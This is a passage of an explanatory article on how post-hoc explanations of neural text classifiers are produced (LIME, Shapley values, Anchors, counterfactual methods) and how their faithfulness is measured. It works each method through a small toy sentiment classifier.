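# Measuring the faithfulness and user-friendliness of post-hoc explanations of neural text classifiers

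## What a post-hoc explanation claims and what can be measured about it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. A neural text classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are tuned during training on texts people have already labelled. The network outputs a score for each label, usually between 0 and 1, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after training, of why the classifier gave a text its label. It may highlight words, state a rule, or show a change to the text that would have changed the label.

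People most want such explanations when the classifier errs. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a film-review classifier. It correctly scores "we never feel anything for these characters" at 0.95 for negative, but it scores "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" at only 0.18 for negative and so labels it positive. The review alone doesn't show whether "handsome" outweighed "unfulfilling", or whether "but" played any part. An explanation offers an answer, which may be wrong, or may be right but of no use to the person who asked.

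### Classifiers as black boxes

The two main kinds of neural text classifier today are fine-tuned encoders and prompted large language models. To make a fine-tuned encoder, developers take a network such as BERT, already trained on large amounts of general text, add a small output layer, and train it further on labelled examples of the task. A prompted large language model receives the text, an instruction and a list of permitted labels, and generates one of the labels.

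Whether an encoder or a language model classifies text more accurately depends on the task. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared three encoders of the BERT family with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On sorting news into four topics, the best encoder led by 94.6 to 91.4 in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every label equal weight. On film reviews, the best language model led by 96.5 to 94.8. Labelling a million reviews cost at least $843 with a language model and at most $33 with an encoder. Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) tested newer language models in *NEPSEE*, a benchmark built from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists. They found a statistical tie on three labels (0.896 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.877 for the best encoder) and a clear win for Claude Opus 5.5 on a five-point scale. In *FrenchNews-7* (2026),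 a fine-tuned French encoder beat three open-weight language models at routing articles to the right newsroom desk. Since neither kind is more accurate on every task, both will probably need explaining for some time.

An encoder gives a probability for every label. Valdes Gonzalez notes that commercial interfaces to language models typically return only a label or a provider-specific substitute for a probability. Many tests of explanations measure how much a score changes when words are removed from the text. If the interface returns only a label, the tester can see only whether that label changes.

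People can't read either kind the way they read a decision tree. In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) attribute this to the generality of neural networks. The same algorithm can classify text or detect cats in images, and what the trained network does depends largely on its data. An observer therefore can't work out from the network's arithmetic what it will do next or why.

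Such a system is usually called a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that its owner keeps secret. In work on explainers (methods that take a classifier and a text and return an explanation), the term has a more practical meaning, which is that the investigator sends texts in and records what comes out, without using anything in between. This is a choice of method, so even a five-line program can be treated as a black box. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) assumes only that one can query the classifier as often as necessary. Some post-hoc explainers, such as gradient methods, also need access to the inside of the network, because they compute how the score responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each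 word.

### Why explain afterwards at all

The alternative is to build a classifier that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a linear model with few terms. Rudin argues that this is the only responsible course for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched the classifier on every input, it could replace the classifier, so every explanation of a black box differs from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the classifier 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. Rudin also denies that a readable model has to be less accurate. Three rules about age and number of past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that is used in American courts.

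The second point applies less well to text. Rudin makes it chiefly for structured data, where each column, such as age, already has a meaning, and raw text has no such columns. On the three-label Nepali task of Baral and colleagues, the best linear model using weighted counts of words or character sequences reached a macro-F1 of 0.766, eleven points below the best encoder. A linear model over a whole vocabulary is also not readable in any useful sense. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* that such a model has thousands of coefficients, any of which may be irrelevant to the text being classified. The first point, that explanations must be wrong somewhere, still holds and is the best reason to measure how wrong they are.

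Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one label on one text, while a global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over all texts. Because a large network is too complex to understand in full, a global explanation is usually a surrogate, which is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, fitted to imitate the classifier's outputs. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that local methods approximate too. LIME, for example, fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs on slightly altered copies of a single text. Someone whose review a website has rejected wants a local explanation, while an auditor deciding whether to license the system may want a global one. Highlights, rules and counterfactuals are usually local.

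### Three forms, three questions

Liao and Varshney interviewed 20 designers about what users of AI systems ask, sorted the questions into nine categories, and matched them to techniques. Three of the categories correspond to the three forms.

A highlight answers the question "Why this label?" by marking the words that mattered. It is based on an attribution, which gives each word an importance score. Importance can mean different things, such as the drop in the classifier's score when the word is removed, the word's weight in a surrogate model, or a gradient. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) shows an example in which several explainers, applied to the same classifier and tweet, give word scores that vary and sometimes contradict each other. A highlight also doesn't show what the classifier does with the marked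 words. Rudin gives a similar example from image classification, where the maps of important regions for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on the same photograph of a dog.

A sufficient rule answers the question "What could change while the label stays the same?" It identifies words whose presence almost always keeps the label the same. Lopardo and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review that praises the menu and the food, and calls the service "not bad" and the prices "fine". The explainer Anchors returned the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". When those four words were kept and others were changed, the label stayed positive in an estimated 97% of the altered copies.

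A counterfactual explanation answers the question "What would have to change to get a different label?" Ramon and colleagues use the definition that David Martens and Foster Provost gave for document classifiers, which is a minimal set of features whose removal changes the predicted class. In their example, a classifier predicts from the films a user called Sam has watched that Sam is male, but it would not do so if *Die Hard*, *Taxi Driver* and *Mission Impossible* were removed from the viewing history. For text, a counterfactual can be a counterfactual rule, which names the words whose removal or replacement would change the label, or a counterfactual text, which is a full rewritten version close to the original that receives a different label.

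Highlights and rules answer different questions, so they can name different words for the same text and both be correct. Some explanations are also easier to check than others. A single query to the classifier shows whether a counterfactual text gets the other label. Checking a sufficient rule takes a sample of texts, because the rule is meant to hold for many of them. To check a highlight, one must first decide what its scores are supposed to predict, which is why so much of the argument about measurement concerns highlights. An explanation that passes its check can still be incomplete, as when a counterfactual shows one edit that changes the label but many other edits would change it too.

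### Faithful, plausible, usable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define the standard terms in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many papers conflated the two, which they considered dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst outcome, worse than an explanation the judge would have distrusted.

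An explanation can be faithful without being user-friendly, or user-friendly without being faithful. Suppose a hotel-review classifier has learned from its training data that satisfied guests use exclamation marks, and labels a review positive whenever it contains one. It labels "Lovely staff, spotless room!" positive, and an explainer highlights "lovely" and "spotless". Almost any reader would accept that explanation, but it is false, because the label stays the same when both words are deleted and flips when the exclamation mark is deleted. At the other extreme is a printout of every weight in the network, which Madsen and colleagues mention as a limiting case of an explanation ("simply print all weights"). The printout would be accurate, but a hotel manager given a hundred million numbers would still have no idea why the review was labelled positive.

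The printout fails on user-friendliness, which is how well people can understand and use an explanation, as shown by their task performance, the time they need and the ratings they give. User-friendliness differs from plausibility because a reader can be fully persuaded by an explanation and still be unable to use it. Schlegel and colleagues describe a person who finds the explanation attached to a misleading claim both plausible and faithful, but might share the claim on social media anyway. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) similarly treats faithfulness, plausibility and "utility" as separate dimensions of quality.

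Good results with users do not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the odd ones, and make better decisions, even though every highlight was random. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the network's reasoning would not have needed the explanation. Highlights drawn by human annotators cannot be used to judge faithfulness either, because they record what a person would rely on. Atanasova and colleagues therefore score agreement with human highlights and faithfulness separately.

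Nobody observes a classifier's "true reasoning process", so every test of faithfulness relies on some assumption about how reasoning shows up in behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature, without endorsing them. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Fidelity tests, which count how often a surrogate's outputs match the classifier's, rely on this assumption. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation is suspect if it changes sharply between two near-identical texts with the same label. The third, which they call the linearity assumption, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Tests that delete highlighted words and measure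 the change in the classifier's score rely on this one.

None of these assumptions is reliable. Rudin gives a strong counterexample to the first. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal record and do not explicitly use race, but race correlates with both. A surrogate built on race could therefore have high fidelity, matching the predictions fairly accurately, while giving defendants a false explanation of why they were flagged. The second can fail because a classifier may give similar texts the same label for different reasons, and their explanations should then differ.

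Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input where it fails, and calling it unfaithful for that reason is not very informative. They asked instead for measures of how faithful a method is for a given task or region of the input space. That request has been only partly met. Sun describes the existing measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so the conclusions drawn from them can vary across tasks and models.

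### A classifier with known reasons

One way round the missing answer key is to explain a classifier whose reasons are known because somebody wrote them down. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, did this with a series of tiny sentiment classifiers, and one of them serves here as a running example. It labels a review positive if the review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". In symbols, for a text x,

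f(x) = 1 if "good" is in x, or if "not" and "bad" are both in x; f(x) = 0 otherwise.

A score of 1 means positive. All other words are inert: adding or deleting them never alters the score. The text to explain is

"The food is good, not bad"

and its score is 1.

The explainer treats f as a black box and can only submit texts and record the outputs, each a one or a zero. The person running the test knows how f is defined and can compare the explanation with that definition.

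This small example has features that make real classifiers hard to explain. Either "good" or the combination of "not" and "bad" is enough to give the text its label. The linearity assumption fails because "not" affects the score only when "bad" is also present. The score has no middle values, so a tester can see only whether it flips, as with a language model that returns only a label. The classifier also misses simple negation. It gives "The food is not good" a score of 1 because "good" is present, and a faithful explanation would have to name "good" as the reason, even though this would look odd to someone who reads the sentence as a complaint.

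f is still far simpler than an encoder with a hundred million weights, so an explainer that describes f correctly may do badly on a real network. Failure is more informative, because an explainer that misdescribes such a short rule, even with unlimited queries, gives little reason to trust its account of anything larger.

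## How highlights, rules and counterfactuals are produced

Nearly all black-box explainers alter the text, submit the altered copies to the classifier and record the scores. They differ in which copies they submit and in how they summarize the results for a reader. In the running example, only "good", "not" and "bad" can affect the score, so eight rows cover f's score for every shortened version of "The food is good, not bad".

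| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| good, not, bad | 1 |
| good, not | 1 |
| good, bad | 1 |
| not, bad | 1 |
| good | 1 |
| not | 0 |
| bad | 0 |
| none of the three | 0 |

If all 30 distinct words in a text might matter, the same table would need more than a billion rows, so explainers sample the rows or search through them.

### Highlights from a fitted line: LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To find its local surrogate g for a classifier f, LIME minimises

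L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

Here L measures how badly g matches f, π gives more weight to altered copies that stay close to the original, and Ω penalises complexity. For text, g is a linear function of which words are present, Ω rules out any g that uses more than K words, and

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², summed over the altered copies z.

The coefficient of each word in g is its importance score, and the highlight marks the words with the largest coefficients.

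Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the released program does at each step. Suppose the text has d distinct words. The program draws a number s between 1 and d, all equally likely, picks s of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. It does this 5,000 times by default and asks the classifier for a score each time. A copy with s words missing gets the weight

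π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) ),

where ν, the bandwidth, controls how fast the weight falls and has a default of 0.25. In a six-word text, a copy with one word missing has a weight of 0.94 and a copy with five missing has 0.06. The program then runs a weighted linear regression of the scores on the presence or absence of each word. It also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which makes almost no difference with 5,000 samples.

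To work this by hand, cut the running example down to "good not bad" and give all copies the same weight. Each copy with one word deleted then turns up a ninth of the time, as does each copy with two words deleted, and the empty text turns up a third of the time. The best-fitting line is

g = −1/18 + 5/6 · good + 1/3 · not + 1/3 · bad,

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For the full six-word text and the default bandwidth, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give about 0.56 for "good", 0.24 each for "not" and "bad", and 0.04 each for "the", "food" and "is". The order is right and the inert words come out near zero. But a straight line can't express "good, or else both not and bad". With these coefficients the line predicts a score of about 1.22 for the original text, which f scores at 1.

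Mardaoui and Garreau also tried a function of this shape, with the words "food", "about" and "everything", on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words. Over 100 runs, LIME gave the three words high coefficients and the rest coefficients near zero, as the formulas predicted. For a linear classifier, they found that LIME's coefficient for a word is roughly proportional to the classifier's own coefficient times the word's weight in the text. These results are reassuring, but they concern classifiers simple enough to understand largely without an explainer.

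The choice of bandwidth is harder to justify. Giving all copies of the six-word text equal weight would raise the coefficient of "good" from 0.56 to 0.73, although the classifier is the same. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the coefficient of "came" was negative with a bandwidth near 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the value. A reader who sees "came" marked as evidence for a label cannot tell that another bandwidth would have marked it as evidence against that label.

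LIME can still be informative when a classifier relies on crude cues. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, the words LIME highlighted included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

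### Highlights from shared credit: Shapley values

LIME's coefficients depend on a choice of weights. Shapley values replace that choice with a rule for sharing credit, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the words and the payoff is the classifier's score. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) explains the calculation using the orders in which players can join. The calculation starts with no words, adds them one at a time, and credits each word with the resulting change in the score. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

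In the running example, the inert words never change the score, so their values are zero and only the six orders of the other three words matter. "Good" raises the score from 0 to 1 in the four orders where it comes first or second. In the other two, "not" and "bad" both come before "good", and the score rises when the second of them is added, so that word gets the credit. The values are therefore 4/6, or 2/3, for "good" and 1/6 each for "not" and "bad".

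Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, give the equivalent formula. For word j in a text of d words,

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S of words that leave out j, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. For "not", only one set contributes in the three-word version, namely {bad}, with a factor of 1! · 1! / 3! = 1/6. The values always add up to the difference between the score of the full text and the score with every word absent, which is 1 here. LIME's coefficients carry no such guarantee.

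An exact calculation needs every row of the table, so the widely used program SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) estimates the values from a sample. As Ramon and colleagues describe it, SHAP fits a weighted linear model to altered copies, much as LIME does. It differs mainly in its choice of copies, starting with those that keep very few words or nearly all of them. It weights copies by the number of words they keep.

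Both methods also need a definition of an absent word. This is simple for f, because deleting an inert word has no effect, but a neural network may react to the gap itself. Many programs replace a missing word with an "unknown word" token. Watson and colleagues found that their film-review network labelled this token positive, so they had to use the word "plate" as the filler when explaining a positive label. They also note that programs fill the gaps differently, so several incompatible versions of Shapley values are in use.

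### Highlights from inside the network: integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, is a gradient method, so it needs access to the network but no deleted words. It picks a baseline input, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the actual input x, recording the gradient of the score F along the way. The importance of the i-th number in the input is

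(x_i − b_i) × the average of ∂F/∂x_i along the line from b to x,

and a word's importance is the sum over its numbers. The importance scores add up to F(x) − F(b), much as Shapley values do, but the baseline is again a choice. Integrated gradients can't explain f as it stands, because f accepts whole words and jumps between 0 and 1, leaving no gradient to follow.

### Sufficient rules: Anchors

A highlight applies to one text and doesn't show which other texts it would fit. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) considered this a serious weakness of their own LIME, because people will apply what they learn from one explanation to the next case whether or not it carries over. They proposed using rules instead, which list conditions and apply only where those conditions hold. The method later became known as Anchors, and an anchor for a text is a set of its words.

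Two quantities describe an anchor A. Its precision is the probability that the label stays the same when the words in A remain and the other words change at random:

Prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) ), where z is an altered copy of x that still contains A.

Its coverage is the share of texts in a collection that contain all the words of A. A long anchor is precise but covers little. The whole text is always an anchor with a precision of 1, and a useless one. Ideally Anchors would find the rule with the widest coverage among those that are precise enough. Coverage is expensive to compute, however, and often there is no collection to compute it on, so the released program looks for the shortest rule instead:

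minimise |A| subject to Prec(A) ≥ 0.95.

Lopardo and colleagues found that the program generates the altered copies by keeping each word outside the anchor with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and replacing the rest with a filler token. The program tests only some of the possible anchors. The 2016 version starts with no words, estimates how precise the rule would be with each candidate word added, keeps the best one and repeats until the rule is precise enough. It uses statistical bounds to decide when it has drawn enough copies to be confident that one candidate beats the rest.

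In the running example, the search stops after one step. With {good} as the anchor, every altered copy contains "good" and the precision is 1. With {not}, the score stays at 1 if "good" is kept (probability 1/2), or if "good" is removed and "bad" is kept (another 1/4), so the precision is 3/4. The precision of {bad} is also 3/4, and that of a word that doesn't affect the score, such as "food", is 5/8. The shortest sufficient rule is therefore {good}. The pair {not, bad} also has a precision of 1, but it is longer and Anchors returns only one rule, so the reader doesn't learn that this pair is also enough for the positive label. Watson and colleagues proposed a procedure called LENS that tries every set of words and lists all the minimal sufficient ones, which here would be {good} and {not, bad}. Trying every set is practical only when there are few words.

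Lopardo and colleagues proved that an idealised version of Anchors, which checks every candidate with exact precision, never includes a word that the classifier ignores. They also found that it can omit a word the classifier needs if that word is repeated. For example, if a classifier labels a review positive only when both "very" and "good" are present, the anchor for "Food is very good!" is correctly {very, good}. But Anchors removes each occurrence of a word separately, so if the review contains "very" five times, all five disappear in only 1 of 32 copies. The anchor {good} then has a precision of 31/32, or about 0.97, which is above the threshold, so "very" is left out. With four occurrences, the precision is 15/16, or 0.94, and "very" stays. Lopardo and colleagues ran the released program 100 times on each version of the review, and in most runs "very" dropped out of the anchor when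 it reached five occurrences. LIME avoids this fault because it deletes all occurrences of a word together.

Repetition can also lead to rules that contain irrelevant words. Suppose the review in the running example contained "good" four times along with "not bad". All four would be missing from 1/16 of the copies, and three quarters of those would also lack "not" or "bad", so the score would drop to 0 in only 3 copies out of 64. Even the rule {food} would then have a precision of 0.953. The idealised version would still return {good}, because it chooses the most precise rule among those of equal length, but the released program skips that step.

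This matters most when a classifier is very confident in a label, because many short rules then pass the test and the program picks among them more or less at random. Lopardo and colleagues observed the effect on neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, trained on three sets of reviews. They compared each anchor with the words their theory predicted, which are those with the largest gradients after an adjustment that favours rare words. The average overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, where 1 means identical sets, and was generally higher for reviews that were harder for the network to classify.

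### Counterfactual rules: SEDC and LORE

For counterfactual rules based on removal, Fernández-Loría and colleagues keep Martens and Provost's definition: a minimal set of words whose removal changes the label. A set is minimal if removing only some of its words never changes the label.

In the running example, no single deletion changes the label. Deleting "good" leaves "not" and "bad", and deleting either of those leaves "good". Deleting {good, not} or {good, bad}, two of the fifteen possible pairs, brings the score down to 0. Deleting all three words also works, but that set is not minimal.

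The obvious way to find such sets is to try all single words, then all pairs, then all triples, and so on. This guarantees a smallest set, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ramon and colleagues tried it on a user who had watched 34 films and whom a classifier had labelled male. The smallest counterfactual contained six films. The last round alone had 1,344,904 combinations to check, and the whole search took almost two hours. For a user with 151 films, the program ran out of memory after the fourth round.

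Martens and Provost's heuristic search, SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), first removes each word on its own and stops if one removal changes the label. Otherwise, it takes the word whose removal moved the score furthest towards the other label and tries removing it together with each of the other words. It keeps expanding whichever set of removed words has moved the score furthest, until the label changes or it reaches a limit. For a linear classifier, this finds the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. For other classifiers, it may return a larger set than necessary or none at all.

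The running example is hard for SEDC because all six single deletions leave the score at 1, so the program has to choose one arbitrarily. If it picks "good", it finds both answers in the next round. If it picks "the", none of the pairs it tries next will work, and it may end up with a set that still contains "the". Fernández-Loría and colleagues' version guards against this by checking every subset of a successful set and keeping the smallest that works. Few real networks have scores as flat as f's, but something similar happens whenever two cues are redundant, since removing either one alone hardly affects the score.

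Ramon and colleagues proposed using a highlight as a guide to get around the problem. Their LIME-C ranks the words with LIME, then removes them in order, highest-ranked first, until the label changes. SHAP-C does the same with SHAP. In the running example, LIME-C would remove "good", see no change, remove "not" or "bad", and stop with a correct answer. It can do this because LIME has already sampled copies with several words missing. Like SEDC, neither method guarantees the smallest set.

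LORE, which Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues published in 2018, produces both a factual and a counterfactual rule from one surrogate. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to generate neighbours of the input on both sides of the label boundary. It then fits a decision tree to the classifier's labels for them. The input's path down the tree gives the factual rule, which Lopardo and colleagues describe as the list of conditions the input satisfies. For the counterfactual rule, LORE takes the path to the other label that has the fewest conditions the input fails.

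LORE was designed for tabular data, but its method can also be applied to the presence and absence of words. A tree for f could test first for "good", then for "not", then for "bad". The text follows the branch where "good" is present, which gives the factual rule {good}. Two paths lead to the negative label. One requires that "good" and "not" are both absent, and the other that "good" and "bad" are absent while "not" is present. The text fails two conditions on each path, so LORE would find the same two pairs as the search by removal. A tree can represent f exactly, which LIME's linear model can't. If f were a large network, the tree would also be only an approximation.

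### Counterfactual texts from a latent space

Removing words can't explain a label that depends on a missing word. If the review were "The food is bad", which f scores at 0, no deletion could raise the score, but inserting "not" would raise it to 1. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept this limit and apply removal-based explanations mainly to labels that need positive evidence, such as spam, rather than to the default label a text gets without such evidence. To explain both kinds of label, an explainer must be able to add and replace words.

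Generating new texts also addresses a complaint about LIME. Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021) point out in *XPROAX* that most texts with randomly dropped words are incomplete or meaningless, and that a very short review yields too few distinct copies to fit a surrogate. The alternative is to generate neighbours with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, a point in the latent space, and the decoder turns a point back into a text. If training goes well, nearby points decode to similar texts.

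XSPELLS, an earlier method, encodes the text to be explained as a point in a latent space, picks random points around it and decodes them into new texts for the classifier to label. It fits its surrogate to the latent points, so it can't give importance scores for words, because no single coordinate corresponds to a word. It outputs example texts with the same label, example texts with the other label, and the most common words in each group.

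Cai and colleagues argue that random points are a poor way to explore a space with many dimensions (theirs has 128), so their method, XPROAX, starts from real texts that the classifier labels the other way. It takes the 25 nearest to the original text as landmarks. It then draws a line between two landmarks, decodes points along it and classifies the resulting texts. From each point that still has the other label, it draws a second line to the original text and decodes points along that too. The nearest counterfactual found on these lines becomes a new landmark, and the process repeats until the landmarks stop getting closer to the original. Finally, XPROAX fits a linear surrogate to the words of the nearest texts on both sides of the boundary.

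Because the neighbours contain new words, XPROAX can give importance scores to words that don't occur in the original. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a classifier had labelled the review "fries are n't worth coming back" positive. LIME and XPROAX both marked "worth" as the main cause. XPROAX also gave "not", which is absent from the review, a high score towards the negative label. Cai and colleagues concluded that the classifier can handle "not" but has trouble with "n't". LIME could not have shown this, because it only deletes words.

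The counterfactual texts vary in quality. For the product-review title "excellent sta for beginning french students", XPROAX produced "the worst book for the french history", and XSPELLS produced "lousy range only". The classifier labels both negative. The XPROAX text is closer to the original, but it changes several words at once, so a reader can only guess that "worst" made the difference. The XSPELLS text has so little to do with the original that it explains nothing about it. XPROAX's designers selected these examples.

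Using an autoencoder means explaining one opaque network with the help of another. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to their own earlier method in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, and found that the results depended heavily on which generator they used. They proposed an alternative, XPROB, which edits existing texts directly and chooses each new word by how often it occurs next to the surrounding ones, using counts that anyone can inspect.

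### Counterfactual texts from language models

Language models write far more fluent sentences than these autoencoders, and several methods use them to rewrite the text. *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes the main predecessors of its own method. MiCE edits a text until the classifier's prediction changes to a label chosen in advance. Polyjuice uses a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for this purpose and lets the user specify the type of edit. TIGTEC masks the words that influence the prediction most and has a language model fill the gaps.

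A fluent rewrite with the opposite meaning need not change the classifier's label. A language model asked to turn "The food is good, not bad" into a negative review might well write "The food is not good", which f still scores at 1. f scores "The food is great, not awful" at 0. This sentence is a very useful counterfactual for f because it changes only two words and shows that "good" is the only word of praise f recognises. But a model told to reverse the sentiment would not be expected to produce it, because the sentiment is still positive. A rewriting method therefore has to take the classifier's behaviour into account to explain the classifier.

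FIZLE prompts a language model to list the important words in a text and then to change them. When Wang and colleagues ran it with Llama 3 8B on news articles, the list included words that were not in the article in 64.5% of cases. ZeroCF, the first of their own methods, takes the important words from an attribution instead. They fine-tune a BERT encoder on the task and apply LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients or a plain gradient method to its prediction. They then put the top words into the language model's prompt, along with the text, the predicted label and an instruction to write a counterfactual.

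FitCF adds worked examples to the prompt. It groups the texts of the dataset by similarity, selects texts near the centre of each group and has ZeroCF write a counterfactual for each. The BERT classifier then labels each original and its counterfactual, and FitCF discards pairs whose two labels are the same. The remaining pairs, ten for news topics and eight for film reviews, go into the prompt as the worked examples, along with the important words of the new text. Wang and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time and found that each helped, and that the number of examples mattered most.

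It is less clear which classifier the resulting texts explain. The important words come from BERT, and BERT checks the demonstrations. But Wang and colleagues judged the finished counterfactuals using the same language model that wrote them as the classifier. A text could pass that test and still leave BERT's label unchanged, so someone explaining BERT would have to run each finished text through it.

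### Why correct explanations can name different words

In the running example, {good} is a correct sufficient rule and {good, not} is a correct counterfactual rule. "Good" also has by far the largest Shapley value. Yet deleting "good" does not change the label, so a reader would be wrong to assume that removing the top highlighted word must change it. A reader shown only {good, bad} might think that "not" does not affect the label.

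Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that even perfect Shapley values can't be used to determine which inputs must be removed to change a label. They compare classifiers with three inputs, all present. In one classifier, either of the first two inputs is enough for the positive label, and in another, both are necessary. The Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in both cases, but changing the label requires removing both inputs in the first classifier and only one of them in the second. A third classifier has the same Shapley values, yet removing the third input also changes the label, even though its value is zero. Adding that input raises the score in two of the possible orders and lowers it in two others, and these effects cancel in the average.

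An attribution can also depend on whether it explains the score or the label. In another of their examples, the label is positive whenever the score is at least 1, and the input has a score of 22. The third feature has the largest Shapley value for the score, 10 against 6 for each of the others. But it has no influence on the label, because it adds to the score only when another feature has already raised the score to the threshold.

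Watson and colleagues found a similar split in a real network that had correctly labelled the text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" negative. Restoring either "choose" or "even" to a text made up only of filler tokens was enough to get the negative label. Replacing any one of "better", "choose", "paul" and "even" in the full text was enough to lose it. Anchors, which averages over many random replacements, needed six of the seven words to reach a precision of 0.95. The results differ because each method uses a different set of altered texts.

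## Testing highlights by removing words

To test a highlight, a tester can delete the words it marks and see how far the classifier's score falls, or delete all the other words and see whether the score holds up. Write s(x) for the score of the label that the classifier gave the original text x, and R for the set of highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

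Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced both measures in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark of texts in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Both measure how much the score of the model's original label drops when the text is altered, even if the altered text receives a different label. A larger drop is better for comprehensiveness, which tests whether the label depends on the highlighted words, and a smaller drop is better for sufficiency, which tests whether those words alone are enough to produce the label.

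For "The food is good, not bad", which f scores at 1, some possible highlights give these results:

| Highlight | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score of it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {good} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {not, bad} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {good, not} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {not} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| all six words | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The highlight {good} has perfect sufficiency (0) and the worst comprehensiveness that f allows (also 0). Both scores are accurate, because "good" is enough for the positive label but f still predicts that label without it. The highlight {good, not} passes both tests, but it is not obviously the better explanation. Adding "not" improves comprehensiveness only because deleting it blocks the other way f can reach a positive label, and a reader could easily conclude that f treats "not" as praise.

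A highlight that covers the whole text also passes both tests, so the tests have to limit the highlight's length. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) follows DeYoung and colleagues in averaging each measure over five highlights, which contain the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

### Testing an order or a list of scores

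An attribution also puts the words in order, and the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) tests that order. The tester removes the words one by one and averages the fall in the score over all the steps. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write it as

AOPC = (1/N) · Σ [ s(x) − s(x without the first i words) ], summed over i = 1 to N,

where N is the number of words. Removing the most important words first gives a version of comprehensiveness, and removing the least important first gives a version of sufficiency.

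Removing the three active words of the running example in the order good, not, bad produces falls of 0, 1 and 1, so the AOPC is 2/3. The order not, bad, good produces falls of 0, 0 and 1, for an AOPC of 1/3. The other four orders each give one of these two values, so even a perfect attribution scores only 2/3, and the worst scores 1/3. The order not, good, bad also scores 2/3, although "good" should come first. The sufficiency version catches this mistake because it removes the words in reverse, which gives 2/3 for this order, the worst possible result, but 1/3 for the order good, not, bad.

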